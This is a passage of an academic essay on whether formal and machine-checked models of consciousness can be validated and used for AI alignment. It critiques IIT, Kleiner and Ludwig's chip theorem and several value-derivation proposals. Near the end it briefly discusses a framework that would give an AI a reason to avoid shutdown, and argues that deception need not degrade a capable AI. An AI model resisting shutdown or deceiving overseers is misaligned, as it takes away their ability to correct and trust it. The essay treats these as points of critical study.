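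Spivack describes the theorem about transputation as having "zero custom axioms". This is a merit, because a false custom axiom can't be what made the proof work. But an assumption about consciousness is still an assumption when it is written as a definition, and it then doesn't appear in the list of axioms. As with Kim's proof about the Trinity, a reader who disagrees has to argue about the definitions.

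In *Beyond the Abstraction Fallacy*, Spivack compares his work with an argument by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. Lerchner holds that physical events count as a computation only when a conscious observer assigns meanings to them, so computation cannot produce consciousness. Critics reply that this assumes its conclusion. Spivack says his own proof avoids this circularity because its premises do not mention consciousness. If so, the proof cannot reach a conclusion about consciousness without an added premise that conscious systems must perform transputation or satisfy the seven conditions. People who think computers could be conscious reject that premise.

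Spivack acknowledges this more clearly elsewhere. In his summary of the computability result, he lists the premise that his framework correctly captures necessary conditions for experience, and calls this "the key open philosophical question". An abstract for one of his overviews also separates the Lean certificates from what he calls "interpretive bridges" to consciousness. Readers who see only the claim that machine-checked theorems exclude conscious language models could easily miss this premise.

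He presents the seven conditions as a criterion for genuine agency in one essay and as "the formal analogue of sentience" in another. Agency and experience may well be different, since people usually regard a chess program as choosing moves without feeling anything, and someone in pain may be unable to act. The Lean theorem would be the same under either description, so it does not establish which, if either, is correct.

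The account of self-knowledge has also changed. In *On The Formal Necessity of Trans-Computational Processing for Sentience*, Spivack (2025) based his argument on "perfect self-containment", defined as a system's complete internal representation of its own state. Condition 4 now requires a system's model of itself to be incomplete. Such changes can improve a theory, but each version needs its own reasons for thinking that it describes sentience.

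The names of theorems need checking as well. Spivack gives `stateful_not_OSIAM` as the Lean name of his theorem that stateless systems, which keep no lasting record, fall outside the category. The name seems to mean that stateful systems do. It may only be a poor label, but a reader has to read the statement in the Lean file to know what Lean verified.

The most serious difficulty is that Spivack leaves open whether any living thing meets his conditions. People cannot predict for every program whether it will stop, and nobody has shown that human choices are uncomputable. If they are computable, condition 5 would exclude humans as well as language models, and the sensible response would be to reject the definition.

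## Whether a verified model of consciousness can be tested against consciousness itself

If Spivack's seven conditions for sentience turned out to exclude humans, he would have to change the conditions, whereas a developer whose bill-paying program violates its specification changes the program.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper's list has "butter" and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and crossing out the word would not correct it. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

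A specification prescribes what code should do, while a model of consciousness describes what consciousness is like. When a computer verifies a program, it compares the two things that should agree, the code and the specification. When it verifies a theorem about consciousness, it compares the theorem with the model's axioms, but it doesn't check whether the axioms match people's experience. If they don't, the model is wrong, and only validation can find the error.

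### What a test would need

Suppose Mira is under a general anaesthetic, and a theory implies that she is in pain. To test the theory, researchers need it to predict something they can measure in Mira's brain. They also need a sign of pain that does not come from the theory. If a rival theory explains all the earlier results equally well, they also need a case where the two theories predict different things.

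The independent sign is the hardest to get, because Mira cannot report anything and even reports are indirect evidence. Rushby and Sanchez (2018) point out in *Technology and Consciousness* that people are aware of their own experience and can believe what others tell them about theirs, but cannot examine experience independently.

Researchers therefore start with healthy adults who are awake, because almost everyone trusts their reports. *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness* (Chopra, 2026) proposes requiring researchers to choose one measurable aspect of human consciousness, build a model that predicts it, and test the model on people before applying it to AI systems. Astronomers similarly learn on Earth how water affects light, then look for the same pattern in the light from a distant planet.

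Chopra would give a theory more credit for surprising predictions. Suppose a theory predicted that stimulating one part of the brain at a certain frequency would make people report seeing red when shown green. If they did, confidence in the theory should rise a great deal. The researchers would still have to rule out that the stimulation had only made people swap the words "red" and "green".

Chopra also discusses the circularity of this method, in which researchers need a test for consciousness to validate a theory and a theory to validate the test. He replies that other sciences face the same problem and escape it by starting from clear cases. This works for people, since nearly everyone agrees that they are conscious when awake and unconscious in dreamless sleep. There are no agreed cases among machines, so judgments about machine consciousness depend entirely on how far a theory validated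 on people applies to machines.

### Whether Φ has a definite value

A theory makes no measurable prediction if its formula has no definite result. Integrated information theory has the most detailed formula of any theory of consciousness. Hanson and Walker (2023) showed in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* that the formula in version 3.0, published in 2014, often has many results.

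Their main example has two logic gates, both currently off. One turns on if both gates were on a moment ago (AND), and the other turns on if at least one was (OR). Part of the calculation looks for the set of gates whose earlier state the AND gate's present state constrains most, as an integrated whole. Three sets tie with a score of 1/6: the AND gate, the OR gate and the pair. The same happens with later states. The theory needs a single winner, because the next step also uses the probabilities that belong to the winning set. If one considers only the AND gate and chooses the pair both times, the result is

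(1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36.

Choosing the AND gate alone both times gives

(1/6 + 1/4) × 1/6 = 5/72,

which is half as much. The fractions in brackets measure how far the probabilities of causes and effects differ from what they would be without any constraint. When Hanson and Walker followed every tie through the full calculation, they found 83 possible values of Φ for the two gates. One was zero, so the theory gave no verdict on whether the gates were conscious at all.

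They then recalculated Φ for ten systems from published work. Only one, a model of a photodiode, had a single value. A model of three parts of the yeast cell cycle had 244 values between 0 and 0.83 bits. The original study, which Walker had helped to write, had reported 0.09. For three of the ten systems, both zero and positive values were possible.

Other researchers had proposed four ways to deal with ties, and Hanson and Walker find fault with each. Choosing the largest or the smallest set fails when the tied sets are the same size. Adding the tied values always gives one result, but it discards the probabilities that the theory uses to describe what an experience is like. Rejecting all the tied sets gives the AND and OR gates a Φ of zero, even though each gate plainly combines information from both.

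Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, which would be a problem for applying the theory to brains. Their argument contains a counting error. They put the number of ways to divide n equal units of probability among n states at no more than n², but three units can be divided among three states in ten ways, and the number soon grows far beyond n². How often ties would occur in a large system is therefore still an open question. The counts of 83 and 244 also do not carry over to version 4.0 of the theory, which uses a different measure of distance and has its own rules for ties.

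Another problem does carry over. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, observe that the formula suits toy systems of logic gates, which have a fixed set of states and no memory of anything before the present one. Real systems are seldom like this. For example, the formula requires treating all values as equally likely, which is impossible for the voltage across a neuron's membrane because it varies continuously and has no exact upper limit.

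Memory can also leave Φ undefined. Suppose a person takes one step left or right every second, depending on a coin toss, and an observer records only whether the person is to the right of a certain door. Someone one step to the right of the door has a 50 percent chance of no longer being to its right a second later, while someone a hundred steps away has no chance of leaving so soon. The record "right of the door" therefore doesn't determine the probability of the next record, which the formula requires. Researchers applying the theory must compare every possible way of dividing a system into parts, moments and states, and a single division with this defect is enough to leave Φ undefined.

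Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Integrated information theory* that version 4.0 of the theory still produces no result for a brain, and that nobody has calculated its quantities for a realistic model of any physical system. By contrast, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, who support the theory, describe its mathematics in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* as an effort to capture the postulates "faithfully and uniquely". They begin by assuming that the world consists of discrete units with known probabilities of change. The memory problem does not arise for such units, but someone has to show that a brain can be described that way without losing what matters.

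A proof assistant would help here, because a function in Lean must return exactly one value for every input. Anyone who formalized Φ would have to choose a rule for ties and decide what kinds of system the definition covers, but Lean could not show which rule is right.

The theory has nonetheless led to useful measurements. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response, which is varied and widespread in people who are awake but local and largely uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. The perturbational complexity index summarizes this difference as a number, which doctors use to assess brain-injured patients. Barrett and colleagues call the index a proxy for Φ. It is not an approximation, because that would need a known limit on its error, and nobody can state one for a quantity that has no defined value in a brain. The index fits weaker versions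 of the theory just as well, and arguably the rival global workspace theory too.

### Systems that behave alike

Even a well-defined formula might be impossible to test. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, which concerns theories that tie consciousness to a system's internal causes and effects. In one such theory, integrated information theory, a network can have a positive Φ only if it contains feedback.

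Any network with feedback has a counterpart without it that produces the same outputs, at least for a run of limited length. For example, a device that receives a pulse or no pulse each second can show whether the number of pulses so far is odd by using one memory cell that feeds its value back to itself. For a run of three seconds, an engineer could instead use two gates in a row. The first determines whether the first two seconds contained an odd number of pulses, and the second combines that result with the third second's input. A longer run needs more gates.

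Doerig and colleagues apply this to a system that reports its experiences. Its unfolded counterpart would give the same reports, yet the theory implies that only the original is conscious. Researchers cannot test this by comparing the reports, because they are identical. Nor can they use brain scans or wiring diagrams, because they would first have to know which kinds of wiring are associated with consciousness. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) traces the problem to the lack of a necessary link between the process supposed to generate consciousness and any particular behavior.

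Defenders of these theories can reply that no human being is an unfolded network. Marshall and colleagues propose to test integrated information theory mainly on healthy adults and then extend it to machines, with as much confidence as the human tests justify. Physicists reason similarly about the inside of a black hole, which they cannot observe. The reply is fair, but in human brains feedback always comes together with the functions it serves, such as holding a picture in mind. Tests on people may therefore fail to show whether consciousness depends on the feedback or on those functions, and the two hypotheses imply different conclusions about exactly the machines to which researchers want to extend the theory.

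Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turn this into a general dilemma. They describe an experiment as producing two kinds of data. The experimenter uses the theory and a brain scan to predict what a person experiences, and also infers the experience from what the person says or does. If the prediction is "cat" and the person says "dog", the experiment counts against the theory.

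In the first case, the two kinds of data are independent, so the inside of a system can change while its reports stay the same. If prediction and report agree on "cat" for a person, an experimenter could replace that person with a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside, such as a computer that emulates the brain's responses. For any theory with some content, there is a replacement whose internal data lead to a prediction other than "cat". The experimenter still infers "cat" from the report, so the theory is false. This applies to almost every current theory, including those that give feedback no role.

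If the theory derives its predictions from the reports, for instance by defining consciousness as the ability to report, the prediction and the inference can never disagree, so no experiment could count against the theory.

The first half of the dilemma requires the experimenter to trust the replacement's reports as much as a person's, which few researchers would do. They believe people partly because people have brains like their own, so in practice their inferences already depend to some degree on what is inside the subject. This partial dependence avoids both halves of the dilemma, but the more an experimenter's trust depends on the subject having a human brain, the less the experiment can reveal about a system without one, such as an AI.

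Kleiner and Hoel also warn against dismissing a theory just because its predictions sound absurd. Critics of integrated information theory often mention large grids of inactive logic gates, which can have an enormous Φ. Barrett and colleagues reply that the experience of such a grid would never change and would resemble empty space, so a high Φ need not mean a rich mental life. Many people will still find this hard to believe, but their disbelief is not an empirical test of the theory.

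### An experiment designed by rivals

Researchers have tested some predictions on people. The Cogitate Consortium compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. The second theory, like the Blums' machine, associates consciousness with broadcasting information across the system, and it gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central role in the broadcasting. Leading supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on which results would count against each theory. Researchers who belonged to neither group carried it out.

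The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetoencephalography in 102, and with electrodes already implanted for medical reasons in 34 epilepsy patients.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
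|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The back of the cortex is enough | The prefrontal cortex must also carry it | Both regions revealed the kind of picture, but the prefrontal cortex did not reveal details such as its orientation |
| How does activity follow the picture over time? | The back of the cortex stays active while the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, and the second prefrontal response was generally missing |
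| Which regions synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | Frontal and early visual areas synchronized, but the lasting synchronization at the back was missing |

Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support integrated information theory, and Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory, helped write the published report, which concludes that the results substantially challenge central claims of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes were too sparse to detect the missing synchronization, and supporters of the workspace theory suggested that people had stopped attending to the pictures before they disappeared. In 2023, when the first results became public, Koch also conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David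 Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years.

The experiment shows that supporters of rival theories can commit to predictions that may fail. It tested the mathematics only indirectly, since nobody calculated Φ for any participant. The predictions about the back of the cortex rely on further assumptions about how neurons there are connected, and a supporter can blame a failed prediction on one of those assumptions rather than on the theory. All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception.

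### What structure and function may leave out

Some philosophers think a theory could pass every such test and still leave out experience. Chalmers argues that a physical theory describes how things are arranged and how they change, and that only more facts of this kind can be derived from it. How red looks to someone does not seem to be such a fact. A similar argument uses philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing. If zombies are possible, then facts about structure and behavior do not determine whether a being has experiences. Formal theories seem especially vulnerable to this objection, because their axioms can fit anything with the right structure, such as the office network in the last section.

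Functionalists answer that consciousness arises from what the brain does, so any system that did the same things would be conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a complete theory would explain why people notice pain, avoid it, remember it, talk about it, and insist that the theory leaves something out. In his view, nothing would then remain to explain, and a zombie would make no more sense than something that did everything a living cell does without being alive.

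Proponents of integrated information theory reject functionalism but still look for a match between structures. Barrett and colleagues describe an explanation of why visual experience seems spread out in space. In a grid of connected units, groups of neighboring units overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can distinguish in their field of view. The explanation does not require a value for Φ and could direct researchers to parts of the brain with grid-like connections. But groups of neighboring towns on a paper map overlap in the same pattern, and few people think the map experiences space. The match supports a claim about how experience is organized in things that have it, but identifying those things requires the theory's other assumptions.

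A functionalist could accept a well-tested model of attention, report and self-monitoring as a model of consciousness. Chalmers could accept the same model and evidence, but would want a further law connecting these functions with experience. No experiment proposed so far would settle which of them is right, though both could use the model to predict when a patient will be able to report pain.

### A theorem about computer chips

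In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) offer a proof about AI consciousness that does not rely on any single theory. Its main premise is that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that a conscious system changes over time differently than a theory that omits consciousness would predict. In their example, a theory of how a car responds to its pedals and steering wheel will make wrong predictions if it ignores a heavy box in the trunk. The box is therefore dynamically relevant, while the color of the seats is not.

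The proof also uses a fact about hardware. Manufacturers verify the design of a processor before production and test the finished chips afterwards, so that the chips behave as a theory of computation prescribes. In the simplest case, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an AI system on such a chip is conscious.
2. By the main premise, its actual behavior differs from what the theory of computation prescribes, since that theory leaves consciousness out.
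3. Verification ensures that the chip's actual behavior agrees with that theory.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the AI system is not conscious.

The full proof extends this to effects below the level of computation, such as quantum effects in the chip's materials. For that, Kleiner and Ludwig also assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation.

They consider several objections. Real verification is imperfect, but they expect the errors it misses to be random and the effects of consciousness to be systematic. The theorem also does not imply that deterministic systems lack consciousness. It applies to the chip because engineers force the chip to follow a formal system that has no place for consciousness, and nobody does this to a brain. The chip is made to match its specification, as the shopper fills his basket to match his list, whereas a theory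 of the brain has to match the brain.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a proof assistant could probably confirm that it does. But Kleiner and Ludwig state in their abstract that they do not establish the main premise. In an earlier version, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn’t conscious* (2023), they wrote that there is "a very good, if not compelling, reason" to accept it. Their reason is that experiments on consciousness make sense only if consciousness can affect what people report. The published paper keeps this argument but claims only that the premise is plausible.

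The theorem's premise implies that conscious brains depart from what quantum theory predicts. One step in the proof shows that if consciousness is dynamically relevant compared with any scientific theory, it is also dynamically relevant compared with the most fundamental one, which for practical purposes is quantum theory. Someone who thinks consciousness is a physical process can deny that brains depart from quantum theory and still hold that consciousness affects reports. The box in the trunk changes the car's path, but a complete physical description of the car includes the box and correctly predicts that path. Functionalists can therefore reject the premise without giving up experiments on consciousness.

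### Gödel's theorems and the human mind

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no formal system could capture the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. If they are right, humans do something no algorithm can do, which is the evidence missing from Spivack's account. The argument supposes that some consistent formal system F proves exactly those mathematical statements that a human mathematician could ever prove:

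1. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G.
2. The mathematician can see that G is true, because G amounts to the claim that F does not prove it.
3. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to the second step. The mathematician can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that as well. To go further than F, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. A system that matched everything a person could prove might be far too complicated for that person to tell whether it is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that people might be machines without being able to find out which ones.

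People may not be consistent either. Gödel himself wrote inconsistent axioms for his ontological argument. Lucas replied that people who discover a contradiction give up one of the beliefs that led to it rather than believe everything. This is true, but a program can also revise its axioms when it finds a contradiction.

Gödel argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind can do mathematics that no machine can, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. If a machine could match the mind's mathematics, then by the incompleteness theorem, there would be such a problem that the machine could not solve, and the mind could not solve it either. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines but did not claim to have proved it. Most logicians accept his either-or conclusion, provided that it makes sense to speak of everything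 a mathematician could prove with unlimited time and no mistakes.

A formal model of consciousness can still be useful. If Lucas and Penrose are right, no program can match all of human mathematics, but a model of pain or sleep does not have to. If they are wrong and people are machines, some formal system describes Mira's mind exactly, but researchers would still have to find out whether a given Lean file contains it. A model can also be accurate without settling every question about its subject, as the Game of Life shows. If a model predicted which unresponsive patients were conscious better than the magnetic pulse does, it would be valuable to their doctors even if some sentences in its language could be neither proved nor refuted.

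## From a verified model of consciousness to the assurance of an AI system

Doctors who know that an unresponsive patient is in pain still have to decide what to do, and so does an AI system that advises them. Basing trust in an AI system on a model of the human mind therefore requires an argument that connects the model to the system's behavior. Two recent proposals are attempts at such an argument.

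### Two proposals

In *Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable Without a Functional Model* (2025), Andy E. Williams of the Caribbean Center for Collective Intelligence argues that AI systems can reliably pursue the goals people intend only if they contain a complete "Functional Model of Intelligence". Without one, he argues, they will eventually fail when they encounter new concepts.

The Functional Model is a set of abilities that a system must have. *The Recursive Coherence Principle* (Williams, 2025) lists six internal functions. Evaluation judges whether a step of reasoning preserves meaning, and modeling updates the system's picture of its concepts. Stability protects sound structures from disturbance, and adaptation changes faulty ones. Decomposition breaks complicated reasoning into parts, and bridging translates between different ways of thinking. Four external functions supply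 memory and movement: storage, recall, fast intuitive reasoning and slow deliberate reasoning.

Williams's proof uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations of formal languages. He treats each AI system as an interpretation of a language about reasoning, and writes a condition φ that holds if the system stays coherent as it encounters new concepts. He assumes that every system has the external functions, and reports a proof that only systems with all the internal functions satisfy φ. One reader commented online that the theory was like formal verification in software engineering, applied to thinking systems, and Williams replied that the analogy was useful.

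The second proposal appeared online in April 2026. Its author points out that formal verification assumes the specification is correct, and sets out to derive the right specification for AI from five axioms:

- Something exists.
- Whatever exists is what it is.
- Something perceives what exists (the axiom of consciousness).
- Nothing can both be and not be at the same time and in the same respect.
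- Whatever exists acts according to its nature.

The paper calls these axioms undeniable because anyone who denied one would have to rely on it. It derives 568 steps from them. An early step is that a conscious being faces a basic alternative between actions that sustain its existence and actions that don't. Later steps define value as whatever sustains the being's "functional identity" and derive norms such as rationality, justice, property and truthfulness.

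### The four steps such an argument needs

An argument from a theory of the mind to the safety of an AI system has to establish four things:

1. The theorems follow from the axioms.
2. The axioms are true of human minds.
3. What is true of human minds settles how an AI system should behave.
4. This AI system behaves that way.

Suppose a theory has the axiom that everyone in pain wants the pain to stop. Lean could confirm in one line that if Mira is in pain, she wants it to stop. For a theory of the mind, a proof assistant can check only step 1, that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Step 2, whether the axioms are true, needs evidence about people, which is hard to get when the axioms concern experience. The axiom about pain probably has exceptions, such as runners who enjoy aching legs.

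Step 3 has a different difficulty, which is that a true statement about what Mira wants does not establish how an AI system should treat her. A nurse who knows that she wants the pain to stop can use that knowledge to help her, by giving her a painkiller, while a torturer can use it to demand a password. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he complained that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. In *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, Spizzirri (2025) names this gap as one of three reasons why attempts to write fixed values into AI systems tend to be unstable. The others are that people hold many different values and that nobody can foresee every situation in which the values will apply.

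To get from Mira's wish to the AI system's behavior, someone has to add a premise such as "AI systems should not leave people in pain they want to end". This premise is optative, and it is a requirement in Jackson and Zave's sense. The argument then takes their form K, S ⊢ R, where R is the premise and the theory of pain is one of the domain assumptions K.

A specification S then has to define what the AI system must do, and step 4 is ordinary verification that the system meets S. Developers can do this for a small program, but they can currently prove only narrow properties of a large neural network.

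### Testing Williams's argument

*The Recursive Coherence Principle* contains a written proof of a closely related theorem, so a reader can test its first step. The theorem concerns a system of several subsystems, each with its own "conceptual space", a network of concepts whose links represent steps of reasoning. A transformation is coherent if it moves the concepts without breaking the pattern of links. According to the theorem, the whole system stays coherent if and only if it has a larger space into which all the smaller ones fit, together with a Functional Model that operates on that larger space.

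One step carries transformations from the smaller spaces to the larger one and assumes they are coherent there, which is not always true. Suppose one subsystem has only the concepts "puppy" and "dog", joined by a link. Swapping the two leaves its pattern of links unchanged. In a larger space where "dog" is also linked to "wolf" but "puppy" is not, the same swap breaks the pattern, because it links "wolf" to "puppy" instead of "dog". Williams could add a condition that rules out such cases, but the proof would then have to show that every coherent system meets it.

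In a later step, Williams claims that the system needs the Functional Model in particular. He cites his own unpublished manuscripts, which he says establish that it is the "only known architecture" able to do the job. Even if so, an unknown architecture might do it too, and his list of future research includes looking for one. The theorem therefore needs a premise that the paper does not prove. Writing the argument in Lean would have exposed both problems.

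Williams takes his answer to step 2 from an earlier framework. In *A Model for Artificial General Intelligence*, he proposes to represent all the functions of human consciousness and cognition, and to validate the list by having people observe their own minds. People can notice some functions, such as recalling a name, but self-observation is a poor way to check whether the list is complete, because people do not notice everything that guides their thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

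The list of functions has also changed, which matters because the proof depends on the list being complete. The earlier framework has units for storing, recalling, detecting patterns and detecting sequences, which roughly match the four external functions in the 2025 list. It has no functional units for the six internal functions, which every coherent system needs according to the later theorem. Its closest counterparts to them are nine "adaptive processes", such as growth, learning and cooperation.

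Williams also reports two case studies. In one, development agencies repeatedly rejected a project projected to have 750 times the impact per dollar of the alternatives, which he attributes to missing evaluation, modeling and stability. Both explanations came after the event. A stronger test would be to rate many organizations on the six functions first and then predict which will make such mistakes.

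Even a sound proof would leave step 3 open. Williams writes that coherence is "not about truth per se" but about keeping meanings consistent. A swindler can be coherent in this sense, because he can reason without contradiction from what his victims believe, what is true and what he wants. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition for alignment. If it were true, developers would have a reason to distrust a system that lacks one of the six functions, but no reason to trust a system that has them all, because the functions don't specify whose goals the system should serve.

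For step 4, Williams leaves building Functional Model components for software agents and language models to future work. Someone would first have to define "bridging", for example, precisely enough to tell whether a given neural network does it, so the comparison with software verification is premature.

### Testing the derivation from five axioms

A counter-model like the one with the two sleepers can test step 1 of the second proposal. In this model, the world contains a clock and one indestructible observer, which can only watch the clock tick. All five axioms are true in this world: something exists, each thing is what it is, the observer perceives, nothing contradicts itself, and both the clock and the observer act according to their natures. But nothing the observer does affects whether it continues to exist, so it does not face the basic alternative that the derivation needs.

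The paper identifies this step as the most vulnerable and invites readers to attack it. An extra axiom would repair it, for example that every conscious being can die and can act to avoid dying. This is true of people, but it is not undeniable in the paper's sense, because someone who says "I will live forever" is wrong but does not contradict themselves by saying it.

The author also recorded a digital fingerprint of the paper on the Bitcoin blockchain and published files that anyone can use to verify it. This shows that the paper existed on a certain date in April 2026. To show that its 568 steps follow from one another, someone would have to write them in a formal language and run a proof checker.

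This proposal does best at step 2, since few people doubt that something exists or that humans are conscious. The argument for the axiom of consciousness is less convincing than the axiom itself. It holds that nobody can deny consciousness without being conscious, but a printer can produce the sentence "nothing is conscious", so the argument has to assume that only conscious beings can really deny things. The axioms are also safe because they claim so little. They would be true of humans, bats and the observer with the clock, so they contain almost nothing about what human minds are like.

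Norms enter the argument through the definition of value as whatever sustains a being's functional identity. A firefighter who dies saving a stranger has not sustained her own functional identity, yet most people would call her act valuable. A reader who agrees with them will reject the definition, however carefully a machine checks the steps that follow.

Applied to AI, the definition would give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because the system would judge its actions by whether they sustained it. The author replies that a system that resists correction claims to be infallible, and that the framework forbids such a claim. But a system could admit that it makes mistakes and still prefer to go on existing.

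It is also unclear which AI systems the norms apply to. The paper derives them for conscious agents that seek to persist, and says that present AI systems are not conscious and cannot become so merely by growing larger. The derivation therefore gives no norms for present systems. Their developers could still require them to be just and truthful, but would have to defend that requirement on other grounds.

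On step 4, the author concedes that turning the norms into constraints a computer can evaluate is an unsolved engineering problem. The author tries to avoid part of this step by arguing that an AI system cannot stay both extremely capable and badly misaligned for long, because deception forces a mind to maintain contradictory models and so makes it worse at understanding the world. But a deceiver needs only a record of what is true and a record of what the victim believes, and these do not contradict each other, as with "The safe is empty" and "Dev believes the safe is full."

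### Models of pilots and operators

Formal models of people already help engineers make machines safer, though in a much more modest role. A pilot has a mental model of the autopilot, a rough idea of what it will do next. When the autopilot is in a different mode from the one the pilot expects, human-factors researchers call this mode confusion. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review attempts to find such confusions by machine before they cause an accident.

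Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyzes an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to end the climb there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off by itself, and a tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft leveled off some 500 feet too high.

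Capture had been armed. But when the aircraft gets close to the chosen altitude, the autopilot enters a leveling-off mode and disarms capture, which is no longer needed. If the pilot then selects a new way of climbing, the autopilot leaves the leveling-off mode, and nothing stops the climb. The only warning is that one small window on the display goes blank.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its climb mode, which has four possible values, and whether capture is armed. He described the pilot with one, whether the pilot expects the climb to end at the chosen altitude. In this mental model, capture stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. The property to check was that the pilot expects the climb to end exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is leveling off. A model checker searched the possible sequences of events and reported a violation. Three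 events are enough to produce one:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the climb end? | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture | climbing | yes | yes | it will end |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | leveling off | no | yes | it will end |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | climbing | no | no | it will end |

Two variables for the machine and one for the person give at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations to examine. The designers can respond by changing the autopilot, improving the display or training pilots differently.

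Rushby admits that he has no direct access to any pilot's mental model and does not know whether his description of the autopilot is accurate. This matters less than it would in a proof of safety, because he is looking for faults. If the checker reports a surprise that would never trouble a real pilot, the designers lose only some time in the simulator. In his view, a complete search of a simplified model tends to find more problems than partial testing of the real system. But a search that finds nothing proves little about real crews, who may hold beliefs that nobody modeled. Bolton and colleagues likewise warn that formal models in general can show problems that the real system does not have and miss ones that it does.

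The method would carry over to AI systems that act for people. Suppose the owner of the bill-paying program presses "pause" before a holiday and expects no payments until she presses "resume". If the developer made each pause expire at midnight, a search would find the conflict with her expectation in three events: a pause, midnight and a new bill. The model of the owner consists of one belief, about what the "pause" button does. The developer can easily test it by asking her, and it would help protect her money without any theory of her conscious experience.

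### Goals defined by a modeled person

A much more ambitious use of a formal model makes the person part of the AI system's goal. The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed this in 2012, whereas Chlipala would keep people out of the top-level specification. Christiano's proposal is a form of what philosophers call indirect normativity. The developers define a procedure for finding out what is good, rather than listing what is good themselves, and tell the AI system to pursue whatever the procedure would produce.

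Christiano's procedure begins with a large amount of data about one person, such as recordings of brain activity. It uses the simplest programs that would produce those data to define the person's mind mathematically. It then defines an imaginary setting in which this modeled person has practically unlimited time and computing power to think, and then writes down a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The AI system's goal is to maximize that score. Nobody could ever run the procedure, so the AI system would have to estimate its result, much as people can be fairly sure that a kind friend would not recommend poisoning a reservoir, even after long thought.

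This specifies an exact goal without requiring anyone to define kindness or justice. The modeled person only needs to reach the same conclusions as the real person, so the definition does not depend on a theory of experience. But the simplest program that fits the data might not model the person at all, and Christiano later argued that another intelligence could have manipulated such a program's output. A mind left alone to think for a million years might also go mad or adopt values that the original person would find horrible. The approach also answers step 3 by assuming that an AI system should do what this person would choose after reflection. People would be much more likely to accept that assumption for someone they admire than for someone they fear.

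June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, presented in 2019, attempts to extract values from brains more directly. Ku wrote her definition as a computer program in a language based on set theory. Its input is a complete causal model of the world, including the human brains in it. For each brain, the program searches for a decision procedure that mirrors the brain's causes and effects, gives a compact account of its behavior, and makes the person come out as rational as possible. It takes the person's beliefs and values from that procedure, including the standards by which the person decides what to value. Under Ku's definition, the person should do whatever follows from those standards.

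Because the definition is a program, a critic can point to the line they disagree with, which is rarely possible in moral philosophy. But the program would need unlimited computing power, and nobody has a complete causal model of even one brain. Even with such a model, two of Ku's criteria might conflict. When a man keeps buying cigarettes after vowing to quit, treating him as rational suggests that he values smoking more than he admits, while taking his vow seriously suggests that he values quitting but fails at it. How much weight the code gives each criterion is a philosophical decision. Ku's answer to step 3 is a theory of ethics on which what people ought to do depends on the standards they already hold. Someone who thinks that a consistently cruel person still ought to be kind will reject it.

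### Gewirth's ethics in Isabelle

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to make the passage from "is" to "ought" itself into a proof. His argument, published in 1978, starts from what anyone who acts must accept:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard my purpose as good.
2. I could not achieve any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as good too.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
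4. My only ground for this claim is that I act for purposes, so I must grant the same right to everyone who does.

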